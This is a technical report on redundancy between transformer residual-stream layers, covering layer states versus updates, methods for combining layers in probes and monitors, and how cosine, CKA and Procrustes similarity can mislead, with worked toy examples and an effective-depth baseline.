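# Redundancy across residual stream layers, and what combining many layers hides

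## The residual stream and the ways to combine its layers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes text through a stack of layers. It keeps one long vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and read it for signs of what the model is representing, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the coming answer will be false.

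The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. Each position in a text therefore yields 48 vectors, or 76,800 numbers. In models of this kind, the vectors from neighbouring layers usually point in nearly the same direction. Replacing all 48 with one vector, perhaps their average, would take much less storage and make training on them require much less computation. Whether this is safe depends on why neighbouring vectors are similar. The two layers may have computed much the same thing, or the second vector may resemble the first only because it started as a copy and a layer then added a little to it.

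### From tokens to output logits

A language model first splits text into tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. A lookup table, the embedding, gives each token its starting vector, $h_0$. Each layer then applies two sublayers in turn. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arrangement that the Llama and Qwen models use. With the layers numbered from 1, it is

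$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}+a_l)), \qquad h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l.$$

Norm brings a vector to a standard size before it enters a sublayer, hence the name pre-layer normalisation. It changes the sublayer's input but not the stream itself. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one number, the output logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities for the next token.

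### Layer states and layer updates

Put the two writes of a layer together as $f_l = a_l + m_l$. Then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_L.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this decomposition. It treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to the stream and reading from it.

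The accumulated vector $h_l$ is the layer state, and the addition $f_l$ is the layer update. The two can give opposite impressions of the same network, as a toy example with three layers and a three-dimensional residual stream shows.

| Layer | Update $f_l$ | State $h_l$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | none | (10, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2, 0) | (10, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (10, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, −2, 0) | (10, 0, 2) |

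Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.98 between states 1 and 2 and between states 2 and 3, and 0.96 between states 1 and 3. But the second update is perpendicular to the other two, and the third is the exact opposite of the first because layer 3 deleted what layer 1 had written. Nearly all the similarity between the states comes from the 10 that the embedding supplied and no layer changed.

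The middle number in this example is readable after layers 1 and 2 but not after layer 3. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. They give limited space as a reason to expect removals, since halfway up a 50-layer model the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints of removal in real models, such as MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, but they did not measure how common it is. Csordás and colleagues use the cosine between an update and the state it is added to as a rough test. A cosine near zero suggests a new feature, a positive cosine suggests a strengthened one, and a negative cosine suggests an erasure. For layer 3 above, the cosine is −0.19. The test misses new features whenever a layer erases and writes at once.

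Recovering a layer's update requires the states before and after it. Subtracting $h_{l-1}$ from $h_l$ gives $f_l$ exactly, but the final state (10, 0, 2) alone could come from either the network in the table or one in which layers 1 and 3 did nothing. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the same limit within the network, where early features remain in the sum but a later layer cannot select one layer's output from it. The update $f_l$ is itself a sum, so if a layer's attention and MLP sublayers write opposite vectors, they cancel and neither can be detected in the state.

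The unrolled sum is always exact, but this does not imply that its terms are independent. What each layer writes depends nonlinearly on what is already in the stream and, through attention, on the streams at earlier positions. If layer 1 had written something else, $f_2$ and $f_3$ would have been different too, so $h_3 - f_1$ is not the vector that the network would have produced without layer 1.

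Normalisation also makes the effect of one layer's write depend on the size of everything else in the stream. RMSNorm, the common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scale. For $h_3$ in the table the divisor is 5.9, so the write of 2 in the third place becomes 0.34. If the embedding were 20 instead of 10, the same write would become 0.17. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling, but that scaling causes the dependence described here.

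Some recent models don't use plain addition. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that adding every output with weight one makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design, each layer receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input and add up to one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model built this way. In these models, subtracting one layer's input from the next layer's input doesn't give the update, because the weights on all the earlier outputs also change.

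*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different departure. The DeepSeek models carry several streams side by side, as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and mix them at every layer:

$$u_l = \mathcal{F}_l(A_l X_{l-1}), \qquad X_l = B_l X_{l-1} + C_l u_l.$$

Here $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $\mathcal{F}_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output $u_l$ back over them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The total of the streams nearly obeys $h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l$, though no single stream does. By design, each column of $B_l$ sums to one, so mixing leaves the total unchanged apart from a small error from iterative normalisation. The layer then adds its output, multiplied by a scale factor, to that total.

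The total hides any differences between the streams, and these can matter. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of the same type, set two streams with similar contents to zero and then restored one of them. Restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent.

### Probes, monitors and the logit lens

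*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes, the standard tool for reading a layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe computes $w \cdot h_l + b$, a log-odds score usually called the probe's logit.

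A monitor flags specified behaviour in a running model, and the monitors relevant to this report work from activations. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents monitoring software that runs a probe during generation and can stop the output early. The usual metric for a probe or monitor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

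In the *Undercurrent* case study, probes on five layers of GPT-2 separated toxic from non-toxic comments with AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. Scores for layers 3 to 11 were within about 0.015 of one another, which is inside the sampling error for 300 test comments. This suggests that the toxicity label is about equally readable at those depths, but it doesn't show that the layers are interchangeable, because two probes with the same AUROC can still err on different comments.

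The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and it applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_l)),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result is the next-token prediction that the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$. That this gives sensible words at all is a fact about training. A network could rotate its stream at every layer, perform the same computation and make the lens useless. The post argues that addition and the usual penalty on large weights both discourage this, so coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. They do not always. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on the model GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens gave no interpretable predictions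 before layer 21, and fits a separate translation for each layer instead. Any method that adds up the states of different layers relies on the same shared coordinates.

The lens also works on individual writes. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies it separately to $h_l$, $a_l$ and $m_l$, partly because opposing attention and MLP writes can mask each other in the state.

### Ways to combine layers

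Several of the common methods end in a linear readout, and for those one formula covers the family:

$$s = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \cdot h_l + b.$$

The methods differ in how much freedom they leave the weight vectors $w_l$.

Concatenation places the states end to end in one vector of length $L$ times the width, and a probe learns every $w_l$ jointly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, describes a linear probe of this type over all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Concatenation loses no information from the states. If $h_0$ is included, subtracting neighbouring blocks gives every update, so a linear probe on the states can match any linear probe on the updates. But the probe's weights are a poor guide to which layer holds the signal. If the blocks for layers 5 and 6 are almost copies, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the score, so a large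 weight on layer 6 is poor evidence that the signal is there. The probe also has many weights to fit, 76,800 for the GPT-2 model above.

A learned weighted sum keeps the original width. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper behind the ELMo word vectors, used one on a recurrent network, before transformers took over:

$$v = \gamma \sum_l s_l h_l,$$

with weights $s_l$ from a softmax and one overall scale $\gamma$. A linear probe on $v$ has to look in the same direction at every layer and can vary only the strength. It cannot take the second coordinate from layer 1 and the third from layer 3. Softmax weights are also always positive, so the sum can never subtract one state from another, and single updates are out of its reach. Signed weights would lift that second restriction but not the first.

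Mean pooling fixes every weight at $1/L$. For the toy network the mean is (10, 1.33, 1.33). A network that wrote to the third coordinate first, then to the second, and then deleted the third would have exactly the same mean, although it ends in a different state. Nor does the mean treat all layers alike. Written in updates it is

$$\bar h = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{L-l+1}{L}\, f_l,$$

so the first update counts in full and the last at only $1/L$.

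Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, pool first over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers. Pooling over tokens is a separate choice, which is also available to a probe that reads a single layer. They also try max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate. On the toy states that gives (10, 2, 2), which doesn't show that anything disappeared. The maximum also depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream and the weights together would not change the model's behaviour, but it would change the coordinate-wise maximum.

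Score averaging trains one probe per layer and averages their outputs:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} (w_l \cdot h_l + b_l).$$

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, use this rule to predict false answers before a model starts writing them. Their probes take the output of one attention head per layer instead of the layer state, but the averaging is the same. They average logits because logits share a log-odds scale across layers and raw activations do not. They also treat which layers to keep and how to weight them as separate decisions, though other work often changes both together. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes a variant that averages only over layers chosen by cross-validation.

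When a separate probe is trained on each layer and their logits are averaged, each layer can use its own direction, but no probe learns from the other layers. Suppose a coordinate varies widely from input to input at layers 1 and 3, and only the change between the two layers indicates a harmful request. Each probe's logit is then mostly noise, and so is the average. Averaging also hides the difference between strong evidence at one layer and weak evidence at every layer. For example, logits of 3, 0 and 0 have the same mean as logits of 1, 1 and 1.

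Attention over the layer axis lets the weights depend on the input. In the simplest version that Meyoyan and Del Corro test, with $v_l$ the summary of layer $l$ over its tokens,

$$s_l = \tanh(u \cdot v_l), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad v = \sum_l \alpha_l v_l.$$

The learned vector $u$ is the same for all layers, so the gate scores each summary by its content alone, and reordering the summaries doesn't change the result. The gate also spreads weight more evenly than the word "attention" suggests. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no layer can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. Llama 3.2 3B, the paper's main test model, has 29 summaries, one for each of its 28 layers and one for the embedding, so no summary can get more than about 21 per cent of the total weight.

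The probe in *Features as Rewards* (2026) normalises the states of layers 20 and 30 separately and places them in one sequence, as though the second layer's states were extra tokens. It then attends over every pair of layer and token, so the weight on each layer can vary from token to token.

A shared feature dictionary does not merge the layers into one vector at all. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one such dictionary on the states of every layer. In outline,

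$$z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h_l - c))), \qquad \hat h_l = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_l + c,$$

where TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries (32 in their default setting) and $c$ is a learned offset. Each state is a separate training example, so a text of 1,000 tokens in a 24-layer model supplies 24,000 of them. Every layer keeps its own list of active features, and the depth at which a feature appears stays on record. The encoder never receives the layer number, though, and it treats a direction as the same feature wherever it occurs. If a network uses one direction for two purposes at different depths, the dictionary files both under one entry. If the network moves a concept to a new direction halfway up, the concept gets two entries, and nothing in the dictionary links them.

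## How similar neighbouring layers are

Arguments for merging layers usually start from a measured similarity between the layers' states. But the same pair of layers can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another. A few very large values in the residual stream can also push some measures close to 1, regardless of what the layers compute.

### Four measures

Cosine similarity compares two vectors for the same token,

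$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|},$$

and researchers usually average it over many tokens. It ignores the lengths of the vectors. It does depend on the axes, so if a layer rotates the stream the cosine falls, although a rotation loses no information.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, compare one coordinate at a time, which they call a unit. If $x$ and $y$ are a unit's values at two successive depths over many inputs, the per-unit Pearson correlation is

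$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}.$$

It ignores the unit's average value and its spread. Each unit counts once, however large its values are.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing whole sets of activations. Let the rows of $X$ be one layer's states for $n$ inputs and the rows of $Y$ another layer's states for the same inputs, with the mean of every column subtracted. Linear CKA is

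$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator also equals the match between two tables of dot products, one table per layer, in which each entry compares two inputs. CKA is therefore high when the same inputs lie close together in both layers, wherever in the space they lie. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either set leaves it unchanged.

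Procrustes similarity turns one set of states until it fits the other as closely as possible:

$$P(X,Y) = 1 - \min_{s,\,Q}\|s\tilde X Q - \tilde Y\|_F^2.$$

Here $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the centred sets, each scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, $Q$ is any rotation or reflection, and $s$ is any rescaling. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) allow any matrix $A$ in place of $sQ$, so their linearity score also ignores stretching and shearing. The score is the share of the variance in the second layer's states that a linear function of the first layer's states can predict.

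Two toy networks with a two-dimensional stream show how far the measures can disagree.

| Input | Network A, layer 1 | Network A, layer 2 | Network B, layer 1 | Network B, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |

In network A, the second layer rotates every state by 180 degrees. The cosine is −1 for each input and the correlation is −1 in each unit, but CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 1. The average of the two layers is zero for every input. In network B, the mean cosine is 0.99, but CKA and Procrustes similarity are 0 because the variation across inputs at layer 1 is unrelated to the variation at layer 2. Averaging these two layers gives (10, 0) for both input 2 and input 3, although the two inputs have different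 states at each layer. So neither a high CKA nor a high cosine guarantees that an average preserves the information in the layers.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both cosine and CKA to compare two versions of a model, because a pure rotation leaves CKA near 1 however far the cosine falls. The measures can disagree less in real networks. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) applies cosine, CKA and two other measures to a transformer for 3D vision. All four showed the same two broad regions of similar layers, but with different boundaries.

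### Measurements between neighbours

Fernando and Guitchounts measured Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 units wide. They recorded the stream before every attention and MLP sublayer, which gives 64 states, at the last token of each of 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia articles. Correlations between successive states were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and both correlations and cosine similarities rose with depth. Both were higher across attention sublayers than across MLP sublayers, so attention changed the stream less.

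These correlations are evidence that coordinates keep their meaning from one layer to the next, which the logit lens also requires. They are weaker evidence that the layers add little. If what a sublayer adds to a unit is uncorrelated with the unit's existing value, $r$ is still 0.8 when the standard deviation of the addition is three quarters that of the existing value.

Lawson and colleagues measured cosine similarities between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens, mainly in Pythia models, after subtracting each layer's mean vector. As they had expected, the similarities rose with model size. Some of the rise may come from larger models tending to have more layers, so that each layer does a smaller part of the computation. Pythia, for example, goes from 6 layers at 70 million parameters to 24 at 1.4 billion.

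The most quoted figure is the linearity score of 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues found between adjacent layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models. When they subtracted each state from the next and scored the updates alone, linearity fell significantly. They explain the high score partly by the small size of what each layer adds. A little algebra shows how strong this effect is. The best linear prediction of the next state is the current state plus the best linear prediction of the update, so the two predictions leave exactly the same error, and only the size of the target differs:

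$$1 - \mathrm{score}_{\text{update}} = (1 - \mathrm{score}_{\text{state}})\,\frac{\|Y\|_F^2}{\|Y-X\|_F^2}.$$

Suppose the score for states is 0.99. If the updates are a fifth as large as the states, their score is 0.75. If they are a tenth as large, it is 0. Neighbouring states can therefore score 0.99 even when the layer's update is not at all linear in its input. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the related point that adding updates to a stream does not make the stream linear in any sense that helps much with interpretation.

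Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with an extra penalty that pulled the cosine between adjacent states towards 1. The states moved closer together in direction but the linearity scores went down, so neighbouring layers became more alike by one measure but less alike by the other. The 650-million-parameter model's average on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1, so the greater similarity did not come from layers doing less useful work.

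Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, repeated the linearity measurement on LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that take both images and text, and again found almost perfect linearity. For the text tokens this was unavoidable, because there were only 1,563 of them in a stream 4,096 wide, and a linear map can generally fit any target exactly when there are fewer points than coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues had already proved more generally that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps can't distinguish between representations at least as wide as the number of data points. There were 21,964 image tokens, enough for their score to be informative.

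### Similarity across the whole depth

Layers far apart can also have similar states, and how often they do depends on the model. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of layers, token by token, on 128 web passages of 2,048 tokens each. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, high similarity was mostly limited to nearby layers. In two Qwen3 models, similarity stayed high between layers much farther apart.

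The paper summarises each model by a representation locality score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the mean cosine over all pairs. It runs from 1.149 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.644 for Qwen3-14B, which correspond to mean cosines of 0.45 and 0.64. The score depends only on that mean, so it can't show which pairs are similar. The evidence for locality is the paper's plot of similarity against distance.

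In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in thirteen models. Nearly all adjacent pairs reached this threshold. For the three models that both papers tested, the two measures ranked the architectures in nearly opposite order.

| Model | Layers | Mean cosine over all pairs, from Yun and colleagues | Non-adjacent pairs with CKA of at least 0.8, from Usama and Jung |
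|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.45 | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.62 | 128 of 595 (22%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.64 | 158 of 741 (21%) |

Several differences could produce this reversal. The cosine includes any vector that all inputs share and requires both layers to use the same axes, while CKA removes the shared vector and can be high even when the axes differ. Usama and Jung also averaged each passage's states over its tokens before comparing layers, and Yun and colleagues did not. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. The cosine is more relevant to pooling across layers, because two layers with a CKA of 1 can cancel when averaged, as in network A.

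A 36-layer model has 35 adjacent pairs of layers and 595 non-adjacent pairs, so similar non-adjacent pairs would outnumber similar adjacent ones 17 to 1 if distance had no effect on similarity. Usama and Jung stress that this ratio ranges from 3.6 to 15.9 across their thirteen models, but no model exceeds the ratio expected from its own number of layers if distance had no effect. Gemma-2-2B matches it exactly because all 325 of its pairs pass the similarity threshold.

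A CKA of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because it was computed from only 512 passages and the streams are several times wider than that. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors that vary equally in all $d$ directions, CKA is about $d/(d+n)$ instead of 0. With the 3,584-wide stream of Qwen2.5-7B and 512 passages, that is 0.875. Real states vary mostly along a few directions, which reduces this bias, and many pairs did score below 0.8.

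Yun and colleagues warn that similar states don't imply that two layers perform the same function. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) likewise calls similarity a useful but incomplete guide to how layers interact, and says it doesn't guarantee that a layer is safe to remove.

### What raises the figures

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of entries in the stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values were 2,622 and 1,547, against a median of 0.2. In this model, such values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

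Take a vector with those two values and give its other 4,094 entries a generous size of 0.5 each. The squares of the two large entries add up to about 9.27 million, and those of all the others to about 1,000. Now suppose that the next layer keeps the two large entries and flips the sign of every other one. The cosine between the two states is

$$\frac{9{,}268{,}000 - 1{,}000}{9{,}268{,}000 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9998.$$

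Nearly everything in the vector has reversed, and the cosine can't register it.

The large entries barely depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on five tasks went from 68.95 to 68.94 per cent. Setting them to zero cut it to 36.75 per cent, so the model relies on them, but only as constants. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced their origin in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, which multiplies the first token's values several hundredfold. The first token's norm and direction then stay nearly the same through the middle layers and across inputs. A high cosine similarity at this position is therefore evidence that a constant persists, but weak evidence of how later layers process the text.

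How much extreme values distort a similarity measurement depends on how the researchers average. Yun and colleagues averaged token-by-token cosines over 2,048 tokens, so one extreme token counts for very little. Fernando and Guitchounts used only the last token and weighted all units equally, so their correlations are largely unaffected. Usama and Jung averaged the states over tokens before measuring similarity, which is riskier. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, a first-token value of 2,600 still adds about 20, a hundred times the typical entry, to that coordinate's average over 128 tokens.

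Ordinary tokens may have a milder version of the same problem. *LastOPD* (2026) averaged the absolute size of each coordinate over all layers and tokens in five models, and the largest average was 32 to 83 times the median. If two 4,096-wide vectors shared a coordinate of that size, and their other entries were unrelated and of median size, their cosine would be between 0.20 and 0.63 instead of 0. The first token probably accounts for some of that ratio, though, because a single value of 2,500 averaged over a text's 512 tokens is about 5, already 25 times a median of 0.2.

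A few directions can still dominate CKA after the mean is subtracted, because CKA gives most weight to the directions that vary most. Suppose two layers have 100 coordinates each and share just one, whose standard deviation is ten times that of the others. With enough inputs, their CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or 0.99, although the other 99 coordinates are unrelated. *LastOPD* computes its CKA maps a second time without the largest 1 per cent of coordinates. This simple check would also suit comparisons between neighbouring layers.

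A mean vector shared by all inputs also raises cosines. If that vector has length 3 at both layers, and each input adds a part of length 1 perpendicular to it, the cosine is 0.9 even when the input's parts at the two layers are perpendicular to each other. Lawson and colleagues subtracted the mean to control for changes in norm between layers. Cosines already ignore norm, but the subtraction also removes the shared vector, which makes their figures more trustworthy than uncentred ones.

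Finally, the stream's norm grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. Lawson and colleagues confirmed growth with depth in the models they studied. As the stream grows, a write of the same size changes its direction less. A perpendicular write of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.89 between the states before and after it when the stream has length 20, but 0.995 when the stream has length 100. Fernando and Guitchounts saw something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where the distance between successive states increased most steeply in the last third of the model while the cosines kept rising. Summaries built from such similarities, such as effective depth, are subject to these distortions unless they include a control.

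### The first and last layers

Similarity between neighbours is usually weakest at the two ends of the network. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, measured CKA between every pair of layers in LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They found blocks of similar layers in the middle, while the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, these boundaries are close to where the massive activations appear and fade, so part of the contrast may come from a few constant values rather than a change in what the layers do.

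Usama and Jung report a different pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, in which layers 0 to 2 form a group with layers 25 to 27. They suggest that the late states return towards the region of the embeddings. The two sets of layers may instead group together because both lack the massive activations of the middle layers, but one of the paper's measurements counts against this. In models with standard attention, the top 5 per cent of token positions held only 14 to 16 per cent of the variance across positions, whereas a dominant first token would account for nearly all of it.

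The recording method alone can make the last layer look different from the one before it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) finds a drop in cosine similarity at the last layer in Llama, Mistral and especially Pythia, and attributes it to the final normalisation, which had already been applied to its last-layer vectors. Lawson and colleagues recorded the last state before that step. It helps to check which version was recorded before averaging across layers, because the average may otherwise mix one normalised vector with many unnormalised ones.

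## How much similarity addition alone produces

Neighbouring layer states would be similar even if every layer added something entirely new. Each state is the previous state plus one update, and in a deep network one update is usually a small part of the total. A short calculation gives the size of this effect, which serves as a baseline for the similarities in trained models.

### Similar states from unrelated updates

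Suppose that the stream starts at zero, that every update has the same length $r$, and that every update is perpendicular to all the others. The state after $l$ layers is then a sum of $l$ perpendicular vectors, so its length is $r\sqrt{l}$. The next state contains the same $l$ updates and one more, which adds nothing to the dot product. Hence

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{l r^2}{r\sqrt{l}\; r\sqrt{l+1}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}.$$

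The cosine is 0.71 between the first two states, 0.95 between states 10 and 11, and 0.984 between states 31 and 32, even though no two layers wrote anything in common. For states $l$ and $m$ that are farther apart, with $l < m$, the cosine is $\sqrt{l/m}$, so states 8 and 32 still have a cosine of 0.5.

Starting from an embedding raises these figures. If the embedding is five times as long as each update, the cosine between states 1 and 2 is 0.98 instead of 0.71.

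The updates don't need to be equal in size either. If each update is perpendicular to the state it is added to, the cosine between neighbouring states is the length of the earlier state divided by the length of the later one. In GPT-2 XL, where the stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, perpendicular updates would give a cosine of 0.957 at every depth.

In a 32-layer network, perpendicular updates of equal size give a mean cosine of 0.67 over all pairs of layers. Yun and colleagues measured lower means of 0.45 for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 for the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. These means are therefore no evidence that the layers repeat one another, but they don't rule it out either, because updates that grow with depth or erase earlier content lower the mean.

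### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out the same kind of baseline for CKA and built a summary of a whole model around it. Effective depth is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(h_l, h_m)\right)^{-1},$$

or one divided by the mean CKA over the full table of layer pairs, with each layer's match to itself included. It is 1 if all the states are alike by CKA and $L$ if they are all unrelated. The paper writes the same quantity as a weighted sum over the distance between layers. That form comes from statistics on time series, where a similar formula converts correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones.

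For the baseline, suppose that the updates of different layers are uncorrelated across inputs and that they all have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance of state $l$ is then $l\Sigma$. Its cross-covariance with a later state $m$ is also $l\Sigma$, because the first $l$ updates are all that the two share. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_l, h_m) = \frac{\|l\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|l\Sigma\|_F\,\|m\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{l}{m}.$$

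To average this over the table, take the pairs in which $m$ is the higher layer. Layer $m$ matches itself with a CKA of 1, and the $m-1$ layers below it, counted in both orders, contribute $2(1+2+\dots+(m-1))/m = m-1$. That makes $m$ in total. Summing over all $m$ gives $L(L+1)/2$, and dividing by the $L^2$ entries gives the mean, so

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

The effective depth is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 for any number of layers. Every layer in this network still contributes something new, so an effective depth near 2 does not imply that the other 30 layers add nothing.

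Two variations show that updates can be more diverse than in this baseline, which Gahtan and colleagues describe as the case of maximally diverse updates.

| What each layer writes | Cosine of $h_l$ and $h_m$ | CKA of $h_l$ and $h_m$ | Effective depth, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content, in directions that all layers share | about $\sqrt{l/m}$ | $l/m$ | 1.94 |
| New content, in directions that no other layer uses | $\sqrt{l/m}$ | $\sqrt{l/m}$ | 1.46 |
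| The same content, copied into directions that no other layer uses | $\sqrt{l/m}$ | 1 | 1 |

The cosines can't distinguish between these networks, but CKA can. It gives the second network an effective depth 25 per cent lower than the first, even though the second is at least as diverse by any ordinary description. In the first network, later writes interfere with earlier ones and scramble the distances between inputs, which lowers CKA. The writes in the second network don't interfere. An effective depth 25 per cent below the baseline could therefore arise without any repetition.

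### Sixteen models against the baseline

The paper measures sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text, each cut off at 512 tokens. For every passage and layer, it averages the states over the tokens before computing CKA. Fifteen of the models have an effective depth below $2L/(L+1)$.

| Model family | Layers | Effective depth | Gap below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, five models | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% |
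| OLMo-2, three models | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% |
| Pythia, five models | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% |

Gemma-3-12B is the exception, largely because of its first token. At layer 7 that token's vector is 11 times as long as a typical vector for the other tokens, an instance of the massive activations described earlier, and longer vectors count for more in an average. The researchers repeated the measurement in four ways: using only the second token, rescaling every token to the same length before averaging, removing the direction of greatest variance from each layer, and removing the top three such directions. Each change put Gemma-3-12B below the baseline, by 27 to 42 per cent. Two other Gemma-3 sizes shifted in the same direction, though the 27-billion-parameter model was only 3 per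 cent below the baseline in one variant.

Gemma's anomaly seems to develop during training. A Gemma-3-4B network with random weights was 44 per cent below the baseline, while the trained model was 2 per cent below it. Gemma models normalise the queries and keys inside attention, but removing that step from the trained models made the anomaly larger, so the normalisation is not the cause.

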